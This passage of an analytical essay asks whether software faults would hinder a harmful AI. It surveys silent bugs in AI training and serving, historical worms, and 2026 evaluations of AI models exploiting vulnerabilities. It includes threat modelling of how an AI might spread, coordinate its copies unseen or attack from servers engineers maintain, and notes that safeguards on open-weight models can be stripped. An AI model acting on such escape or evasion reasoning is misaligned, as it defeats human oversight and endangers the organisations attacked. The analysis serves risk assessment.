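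Silent faults are much more common in PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model's code to make it run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 57 concerned compiler bugs that gave wrong results without a warning, almost as many as concerned compiler bugs that caused crashes. One such silent bug kept a training run of the language model OLMo from converging, so its weights never settled on good values. Li and colleagues also tried five existing testing tools on a set of silent bugs, and the tools together found only about a third of them.

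Two other studies cover DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training a model across many GPUs. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 308 bugs that developers had fixed in the frameworks' own code. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behaviour and failures to build the program. In one less obvious case, Colossal-AI kept loading the same prompts. Almost half of the fixes changed no more than ten lines.

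In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) examined 849 problems that users had run into while working with a framework, excluding any that required a change to the framework itself. Most often the program would not start properly, ran out of memory or performed worse than expected. In 37 per cent of cases, the fix was to change the version of a piece of software or one of its dependencies. This is the problem Lanier described, in which two pieces of software nearly fit and so do not work at all. But users solved these problems, usually by finding a version that fit.

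These percentages don't show how often AI software fails in use, for the same reasons that we can learn little about other software from fault counts. They probably also understate the share of silent faults. A crash is obvious, but people report a silent fault only if they suspect that an answer is wrong and that the software, rather than the model, caused the error.

### Why a crash rarely stops an AI for long

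During training, developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights and the other numbers needed to continue. After a crash, they load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved.

Large training runs would be practically impossible if a single hardware failure ended them. Meta finished training the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, after 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. According to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours at that scale, which would come to about 466 over the whole run. If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of getting through 54 days without one is e⁻⁴⁶⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁰².

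ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has since reported about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs on its own clusters over three months. About 72 per cent were failures with a clear signal, such as an error message. ByteDance's systems typically detected these within about a minute and found the source in two to fifteen minutes. Another 17 per cent were restarts by engineers to change the code or data. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 per cent of its time training productively. Failures are so routine that ByteDance can delay a code change until the next failure forces a restart.

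Many of these failures come from broken hardware rather than faulty code, but checkpoints help with both. In ByteDance's largest jobs, programming or configuration errors caused 41 of the 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. Such an error might crash the job at the same point after every restart, so ByteDance's system can also revert to an earlier version of the code.

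Crashes become a bigger problem as clusters grow. *SPARe* (2026), a design for training on more than 100,000 GPUs, cites evidence that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91 per cent chance of breaking down within three hours from GPU failures alone. The table extends Meta's rate to larger clusters. It assumes that developers save a checkpoint after every training step, so a crash destroys almost no work. ByteDance reports that it can do this while slowing training by less than 1 per cent.

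| GPUs | Average time between failures | Useful time if a restart takes 1 hour | Useful time if it takes 10 minutes | Useful time if it takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 74% | 94% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 27 minutes | 31% | 73% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 minutes | 4% | 21% | 73% |

If restarts are slow, a developer who moved from 16,384 GPUs to a million would waste nearly all of the extra computing power, so unreliable machines could hold AI back. But developers can avoid most of the loss by restarting faster, and they have a strong financial reason to do so.

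A finished model is harder to stop than a training run because each copy needs far fewer chips. At Meta's rate of hardware failure, a copy on 64 GPUs would run for about a month between failures. A company that serves a popular model also runs many copies, so if one crashes, it can send the requests to another. The copies do share the same faults. One of the engines that Liu and colleagues studied crashed when a request asked for its answer in certain formats. But the company could block such requests and restart the copies.

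ByteDance's experience also weakens Lanier's argument that computers will always need crowds of people to look after them. Its software handles most failures without an engineer, though people still replace broken machines and deal with the difficult cases. About 11 per cent of the incidents gave no clear signal. One job that stopped making progress took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding the machines behind a silent calculation error took more than eight hours of testing.

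### Errors that training hides

Chips sometimes give a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is a hardware defect rather than a coding mistake, but it is useful for studying silent faults because a wrong number does the same damage to training whatever its source.

Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some errors behave like harmless noise, while others cause a sudden jump in the loss (the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) or push the weights permanently off course. Repeating the latest training step whenever something looked wrong was an effective remedy, at least in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *TrainSDC* (2026) distinguishes errors that fade from errors that do lasting harm by comparing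 the largest change in the loss with the change that remains when training ends.

Training can correct occasional random errors because every step starts by measuring how wrong the model is now. If a bad number nudges the weights in the wrong direction, the next few thousand steps may nudge most of them back. But faults in code are often systematic, and if one distorts every step in the same way, training will adapt the model to the distortion.

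A fault during training may change the resulting model even when the loss looks normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a company had flagged as defective. The loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart and settled on a different solution. Two models with the same loss could still differ in important ways, such as how readily they refuse a dangerous request.

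Silent faults in code are hard to catch by testing the model alone. *torchtest2* (2026) examined two small collections of real bugs and found that a tool that checks a model before training could not catch 21 of the 27 silent ones, mostly because they were in the code around the model. In one case, a program shuffled its training examples and their labels separately. If the examples were photographs of animals, one cat might be labeled "dog" and the next "horse". Training would finish without an error, but the model would learn almost nothing.

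Tests that compare the software with a version known to be correct can catch more silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers had reproduced from Nvidia's training software, and three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. But there is no general test for silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that a crash is a fault in any program, but recognizing a wrong number requires knowing what the particular program should have calculated.

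### Three silent faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that serves the model, and denies that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

The first fault appeared on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it misrouted 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A person whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the rest of the conversation. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least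 one message misrouted.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a word or character that should have been very unlikely, so someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in software Anthropic hadn't written, the compiler for the TPU chips. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing at random among the likelier ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the likely tokens quickly, but the compiler fault made this method return completely wrong results under certain conditions. Engineers had noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes vanished, and they had added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed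 it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations on these changes and tried them on small groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". That resilience helps users but makes faults harder to find. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that had gone wrong, and because Claude ran on several kinds of chip, different users reported different problems. A single crash affecting everyone would have been much easier to diagnose. The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took another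 two weeks to reach all of its platforms.

### Weaker or more harmful

The three faults made Claude weaker without giving it new aims or abilities, although a person who trusted bad code could still have come to harm. OLMo's failed training run also produced a weaker model, as would shuffled labels or a program that keeps loading the same prompts. So far, silent faults give Lanier's side more reason for hope than crashes do.

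One general reason to expect this pattern is that a model needs billions of weights to work together to do anything difficult, whether useful or harmful, and an accidental change is far more likely to spoil this than to improve it. But the faults people find are also a biased sample, because developers mostly look for silent faults by checking whether a model scores worse than it should on a benchmark. A fault that made a model more willing to help a criminal without lowering its mathematics scores would pass such a check. A safety evaluation might detect it, but only if the evaluation included the right sort of request.

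The pattern also depends on where the fault is. An error in the arithmetic tends to damage everything the model does, but an error in the code that defines the goal of training can leave its abilities intact. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score

*r* − β*D*

where *r* is a reward for answers that people rate as good, *D* measures how far the chatbot's writing has moved from the ordinary language it started with, and β is a positive number that sets how much this distance counts. The second term keeps the chatbot from earning rewards with strange text that happens to fool the rating system.

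If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the whole score, training will raise β*D* − *r*. The chatbot will move as far as it can from ordinary language and end up producing gibberish, which is useless and fairly safe. If the programmer reverses only the reward, training will raise −*r* − β*D*. The chatbot will keep writing fluently but learn to give the answers that people rated worst, which may include abuse or instructions for making weapons. In both cases the program runs without an error message.

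A developer who read some of the output would notice either mistake and probably would not release the model. A smaller fault of the same kind would be harder to notice. For example, the reward might have the wrong sign only for requests in one language, or only for answers longer than the testers usually tried.

Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. When a model gets weaker, customers complain, as they did in August 2025, and the developer finds and removes the cause. Nobody has the same reason to complain about a fault that makes a model more obliging than it should be. The faults that remain in a widely used AI will therefore tend to be ones that don't noticeably weaken it. Silent faults may protect people least from the most capable systems, because their developers have worked hardest to remove faults that weaken them.

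### Faults in the code and errors by the model

AI models also make plenty of mistakes when the code around them is correct, and these can look exactly like the effects of a silent fault. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's model Gemma 3 had to work out the cost of a food order. When run in a trusted reference program, it added up the items correctly and reached $29. In the inference engine vLLM, it set out its working in the same orderly way but reached $100, because the engine had misused a technique that limits how much of the earlier text the model uses. The fault lowered Gemma's accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 30 per cent without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

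The example also shows how to tell the two kinds of error apart. If the same weights give the right answer in another program, the fault is probably in the code, and if they give the same wrong answer everywhere, the error is probably the model's own. *Ekka* automates this comparison. It uses AI agents to match the parts of the two programs, then looks for the first part where their results clearly differ. It identified the cause correctly on the first try in 80 per cent of its test cases, for about $30 each on average, and found four new silent errors that the developers of vLLM and a similar engine confirmed. An AI can therefore already do some of the most tedious maintenance on the software that runs AIs. However, the method needs a correct program for comparison. In addition, about a fifth of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied came only from rounding, not from a mistake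 in the program's logic.

Once engineers have found a fault in the code, they can usually fix it for everyone by changing a few lines. They cannot do this when a model is bad at arithmetic or stops too soon on a long task, because the error comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights. Developers can train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, or have another program check its work. But a model's errors are often partly random, so an agent that notices a failed step may succeed by trying again, whereas a fault in the code may make it fail in the same way every time.

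Both kinds of error can occur together in an agent, where a conventional program turns the model's output into actions and can fail when that output is not what its programmers expected. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a case involving LangChain, a library for building agents. LangChain required output in a particular format, but the model produced a polite offer of help instead. LangChain could not interpret it and raised an error that prevented the user from continuing the session. The model had made a mistake, but a more tolerant program would have prompted it to try again. This is Lanier's brittleness in a modern system, and it occurs where the flexible model passes its output to the rigid program.

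The same study found 71 bugs of this kind that ended a session, along with others that made an agent hang or repeat the same failed request. Some gave no warning. In one, the agent lost track of its task and stopped early, and the user had to look through the chat history and files to discover that the work was unfinished. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classifies 1,268 bugs that developers met while building agents. Neither study measures how often a working agent fails, because people do not report the tasks that went well.

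An agent program that quietly stopped halfway through a task would hinder an AI with a harmful plan. It would also hinder every paying customer with a long task, so developers are likely to fix the problem, regardless of what else a more reliable agent might do.

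## What happened when self-spreading programs had bugs

A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network by itself. Several worms have spread widely despite serious bugs, and researchers who later analyzed them could work out what the bugs had done. Although none of these worms was intelligent, each was unwelcome software running on other people's faulty machines, so they are the closest thing to a historical test of Lanier's hope.

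### Morris: a bug that did most of the damage

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It spread to thousands of them by exploiting faults in standard Unix programs and guessing passwords. It did not delete or steal anything, and Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, judged that it was not meant to do harm. It still caused trouble because many copies piled up on each machine.

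Morris had tried to prevent this. When one copy found another on the same machine, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running regardless. Morris may have wanted to stop defenders from planting a fake copy that made the real ones quit. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, calls the one-in-seven rule "likely the primary cause" of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, explain that the check itself could also fail, because on a slow machine the exchange could time out and leave both copies running. Each extra copy slowed the machine further and made the next check more likely to fail.

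On one machine at the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for the processor reached 100, while the normal level was below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed. At Purdue University, Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not read an emailed warning about the worm. He thought the problem was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

The overload also led to the worm's discovery. Eichin and Rochlis consider the faulty check critical to the worm's eventual "failure", because people noticed their machines slowing down and fought back. They add that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster. The bug therefore helped the worm to spread, as well as causing most of the harm. Programmers at Berkeley had published a first set of countermeasures by five the next morning, and by that evening they had patches for the flaws that had let the worm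 in.

Spafford thought the worm's code was mediocre at best and apparently hardly tested. Some of its other bugs limited its spread. One stopped it from attacking some machines on its own local network, and another let defenders easily protect a machine by creating a folder with a certain name. At least one mistake had no effect. Part of the program failed to pass on information that another part needed, but on both types of computer the worm attacked, data left over from the previous step happened to be in the right place.

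Spafford concluded that the Morris worm would have done considerably more harm if it had been better tested or coupled with something destructive. He was surely right about a destructive version. But if Morris had only fixed the bugs, the worm might have reached more machines while disrupting each one much less, and many owners might never have noticed it.

A bug can make a nearly harmless program harmful. Researchers at Xerox had seen this danger some years earlier, when they wrote worms to do useful chores such as posting announcements. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, says that people gave up on using worms as tools once they realized how serious a malfunction could be.

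### Code Red: a bug that held for a week

Code Red is the best case for Lanier's side. The worm appeared on 12 July 2001 and attacked Microsoft's web server software. It picked its targets at random from the internet's roughly 4.3 billion numerical addresses. A program usually produces "random" numbers with a formula that turns each number into the next, so the starting number, or *seed*, determines the whole sequence. The first version of Code Red used the same seeds on every machine, so each new copy tried the same addresses in the same order as the older copies and found only machines that they had already infected or that were immune.

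A machine infected with the later, corrected version tried about 11 addresses a second. At that speed, the first version would have reached about 11 new addresses a second however many machines it had infected, because every copy worked through the same list and only the one furthest along was trying addresses no other copy had tried. Trying every address would have taken more than 12 years. With a different list on each machine, 359,000 machines could make that many attempts in about 18 minutes.

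On 19 July someone released a version whose only change was a random seed. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute. It stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the history of worms, and it shows that one bug suppressed nearly all the harm for seven days.

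Defenders could have used those days. Two researchers at the security company eEye had analyzed the worm overnight on 13 July, and Microsoft had offered a fix for the vulnerability since 26 June. When the worm resumed spreading on 1 August, it still infected about 275,000 machines in a day, a little under a quarter fewer than in July. Moore and colleagues think patching probably explains the drop. Even after a worldwide outbreak, most owners of vulnerable machines had apparently not installed the fix. By 4 August an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, was using the same vulnerability to install a back door that let anyone control the machine.

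Code Red was also an almost literal test of Lanier's joke. It ran only in a machine's memory, so it was removed when Windows crashed and restarted. But the restarted machine was still vulnerable, and on 19 July so many infected computers were searching for new ones that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the fix. The worm also added to the damage by crashing devices it could not infect. CAIDA, the San Diego internet research group that tracked it, reports that some routers, modems and printers crashed or restarted when Code Red contacted them.

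The mailing-list post *'we should all be uncomfortable with the extent to which luck..'* quotes the group's first analysis, which concluded that "luck, rather than proactive diligence, maintains the stability of the Internet infrastructure". The fixed seed was an example of such luck, which lasted only until somebody changed the seed.

### Slammer: a bug that made no difference

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, had mistakes in the same part of its program but still spread quickly. It attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

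The two mistakes were in the formula for random numbers, and a simplified version shows their effect. Suppose there are only ten addresses, numbered 0 to 9, and a worm picks its next address by adding 2 to the current one and keeping the last digit. A copy that starts at 4 will try 6, 8, 0 and 2 before it returns to 4, so it never reaches an odd number. A copy that starts at 5 reaches only the odd numbers, so together the two copies cover all ten addresses.

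Each copy of Slammer could also reach only some of the internet's addresses. But Slammer's author avoided the mistake that Code Red's first author had made with the seed. Each copy's seed was the number of milliseconds since the infected machine last started, which differed from machine to machine, so the copies together covered every address. Moore and colleagues found that without these varied seeds, the faulty formula would have kept the worm out of large parts of the internet, no matter how many machines it infected.

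The bug did hinder the people studying the worm. With earlier worms, researchers had listed the infected machines by watching a large block of addresses and recording which machines probed it. Whichever block they watched, many copies of Slammer would never probe it, so this method missed them, and the researchers could give only a minimum for the number of infected machines.

Slammer's copies sent out so much traffic that they competed with one another for network capacity, which slowed the worm's spread. That traffic also caused the harm, since the worm contained no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, which the same six researchers published as *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), adds that the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, which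 relieved the networks, but by then the worm had long since infected nearly every machine it could. A fix for the vulnerability had been available for about six months.

### Bugs that spoil the plan but not the damage

In June 2010, a security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. A conflict between Stuxnet and other software on the machine may have caused the restarts. American officials later told The New York Times that a programming error had also let the worm escape from the plant and spread around the world. Unlike the Morris worm, Stuxnet was exposed late, after it had circulated for about a year and probably done most of its damage.

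Ransomware shows even more clearly that a program can fail to do what its author wanted and still harm its victims. It encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the key. In 2015 a coding mistake caused a strain called Power Worm to encrypt files with a random key and then lose the key. The criminals had nothing to sell, and victims could not get their files back even if they paid. Bugs in other ransomware have hurt the criminals but helped the victims, because the encryption was so badly done that researchers could undo it for free.

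Similarly, a fault that kept an AI from reaching its goal might prevent it from doing harm, or the AI might fail after it had already done damage. Lanier's argument covers only the first possibility.

### The worms nobody heard of

These cases can't show how often a bug stops a worm, because a worm that crashes on its first machine seldom gets a name. If people wrote 100 worms and bugs stopped 90 of them, the historical record would probably include only the other ten. Code Red's first version did little damage, and without its successor it would probably be as obscure as Ramen and Lion, two worms from earlier in 2001 that Moore and colleagues mention only as having spread to a limited extent. Lanier could fairly say that a list of famous worms leaves out most of the evidence for his view.

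A few of Morris's failures survive in Cornell's mail logs. Eichin and Rochlis report that the logs show someone testing one of the worm's methods of breaking in, starting on 19 October 1988. On 29 October Morris seems to have tried to send the worm itself through the mail system, which could not work because that system carried only plain text. He returned on 2 November with a version that avoided the problem. The mistake had stopped the worm for four days, and no one had raised an alarm. Many of the worms missing from the record may have failed for good, but some were early versions of worms that later succeeded.

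### What changes if the program can correct itself

A worm cannot repair its own code. A person had to change Code Red's random-number seed, which took a week but could have been faster. Two days after Morris released his worm, a programmer at Berkeley posted corrections to its bugs as a joke, along with the serious patches. By early December 1988, Spafford knew of at least eleven reconstructions of its source code, any of which someone could have repaired and released. An AI that can program could presumably correct a simple mistake in minutes, so a bug like Code Red's would give defenders much less than the week they had in 2001, which they mostly failed to use.

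However, the AI would first have to discover the mistake. On any single machine, Code Red's first version seemed to work properly, because it produced addresses that looked random and tried each one. Only someone who compared several copies or noticed how slowly the worm was spreading overall could see the fault. An AI running in many places would have to share information among its copies to notice such a fault, and defenders might detect that communication.

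Worms are also unusually favourable examples for the view that bugs do not matter, because they are so small. Slammer was 376 bytes long. The TensorFlow container that Zhang and colleagues measured was about seven million times larger, even compressed, and it held no finished model. A worm needs little more from a machine than a network connection and one vulnerable program. A large AI model needs specialised chips and its own software stack, so it could not have run on the small business and home computers that made up most of Code Red's victims. If an AI tried to spread by copying itself, faults and mismatches would probably stop it far more often than they stopped worms.

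But an AI could do damage without copying itself. It could stay on servers where engineers already keep its software running, and break into other machines from there. The engineers would then be maintaining the bulky, delicate part of the system, and only small, simple programs would have to work on the victims' computers.

The worms are stronger evidence for Lanier's side on whether bugs lead to discovery. The Morris worm spread over hours, and its bug made machines too slow for their owners to ignore, so people had a reason to look for it and time to respond. A bug that only left an odd line in a log would have helped defenders only if someone had read the log. Slammer was even more conspicuous than the Morris worm, but it had finished spreading before anybody could act. An AI that worked carefully over weeks would leave more time for a clumsy mistake to expose it, though it might also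 make fewer mistakes.

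## How well AI systems now find and exploit software faults

People found the vulnerabilities and wrote the exploits that every worm in that history used. In 2026 AI models became good at both. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which a person told a model to attack something, so it is better evidence of what the models can do than of what they would do unprompted.

### Old faults in well-tested programs

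Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and the skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

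The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code and try things out. They started each copy of the model on a different file and used a final copy to filter out findings that were real but trivial.

The oldest fault Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. This omission was harmless in ordinary use, but Mythos Preview found that a start about two billion away from any real value would overflow the arithmetic that compares positions. That start would then count as both low enough for OpenBSD to delete its last record of missing data and high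 enough for it to add a new record after that one. OpenBSD would try to attach the new record to the deleted one and crash.

That search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The OpenBSD fault only lets an attacker crash machines. A 17-year-old fault in FreeBSD, a related system, was worse, and it closely resembles the missing check on the customer's name. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied part of an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, but its length check allowed up to 400. Mythos Preview found the fault and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server. The attack code was too long for one message, so the model split it across six. Nobody helped the model after the initial request, but the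 exploit was easier to write because several standard protections happened not to cover this code.

The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzz-tested heavily. The fault appears only if a single frame contains 65,536 slices, and real videos use a handful. Ordinary use and random testing therefore missed it for years, but someone reading the code could see that the slice count might get that high. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit.

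### From a fault to an exploit

Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them. When the researchers gave it faults in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. These were 181 successful attempts, not 181 different faults, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed all the faults. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection, so none of the exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

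In a broader test, the researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused many minor crashes but never took control of a program, whereas Mythos Preview took complete control of ten. That is a low rate, but it may be enough for an attacker who can choose among targets.

A single vulnerability often allows only one forbidden act, such as reading protected memory. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or four Linux vulnerabilities into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

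### How much outsiders have confirmed

Most of these claims rested on Anthropic's word when it published them. Over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so the company withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April, but not that they were correct. Anthropic extrapolated its claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities from 198 reports that it paid outside contractors to check. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, but Anthropic had sent them the bugs it thought most severe, so the remaining reports may be less accurate.

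The Firefox results have better support. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms that a single release fixed 271 bugs the model had identified, 180 of which Mozilla's developers rated high severity. Mozilla worked with Anthropic, but it had no reason to spend its engineers' time on bugs that weren't real. It does not normally build exploits to test its ratings, so the figure of 180 does not show how many of the bugs could be used in an attack.

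The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tried several companies' models on its own research platform and reports that all the models found flaws worth fixing.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

Finding a way into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. To test more of the attack, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to break into one machine after another. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

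Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed both ranges.

| Model | Result reported | Simulated network | Successful runs |
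|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

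The rise from three to six could be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the newer one would have at least three more successes about one time in eight. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

If the 32 steps were equally hard, finishing three runs in ten would mean the model completed each step about 96 per cent of the time, and finishing six in ten would mean about 98 per cent. Both rates are higher than the 90 and 95 per cent used in the earlier calculation about long plans, although they include the model's retries within a run. At least on a network like this one, the length of a 30-step plan no longer hinders the model as much as Lanier's side might have hoped.

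But the network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, and it contained vulnerabilities for the model to find. It had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, as in the earlier calculation's case where nobody notices a failed try. With a 30 per cent chance of success per run, an attacker who could make five unnoticed tries would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time. If half the failures led to discovery and ended the attempt, the chance of success could not exceed about 46 per cent, however many tries the attacker planned.

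AISI answered part of this objection with a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs. The models received a goal and no further help. They formed hypotheses about the target services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

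GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for a single run. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

Zero Energy had automated software watching its machines for signs of attack, but no people or AI responded to what it found. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and also some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A fault in the test also helped the models, because a misconfigured router let them reach internal services without breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted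 in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra goals to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the challenges Irregular rated easy, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

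Attackers may soon be able to get such a model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI does not claim to know whether these models will match Mythos Preview as quickly.

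### The patch gap

When a software company fixes a vulnerability, it also reveals where the vulnerability was. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update to work out what the old version did wrong, which makes it much easier to design an attack on anyone who has not installed the update. Code Red and Slammer both did their damage after Microsoft had offered fixes for the faults they used, on computers that had not installed them.

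Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. (An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public.) The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, then timed Mythos Preview on the same task, using recent patches.

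Anthropic's Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Half of these patches had been visible in Mozilla's public source code for at least 19 days before they reached users. Windows is harder because its source code is secret, so the model had to work from the compiled files. It built eight exploits that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, from 21 patches. They cost about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

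Microsoft's service for updating company computers, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one whose exploitation Microsoft had rated unlikely. A company that used these ratings to decide which updates could wait might have postponed the wrong ones.

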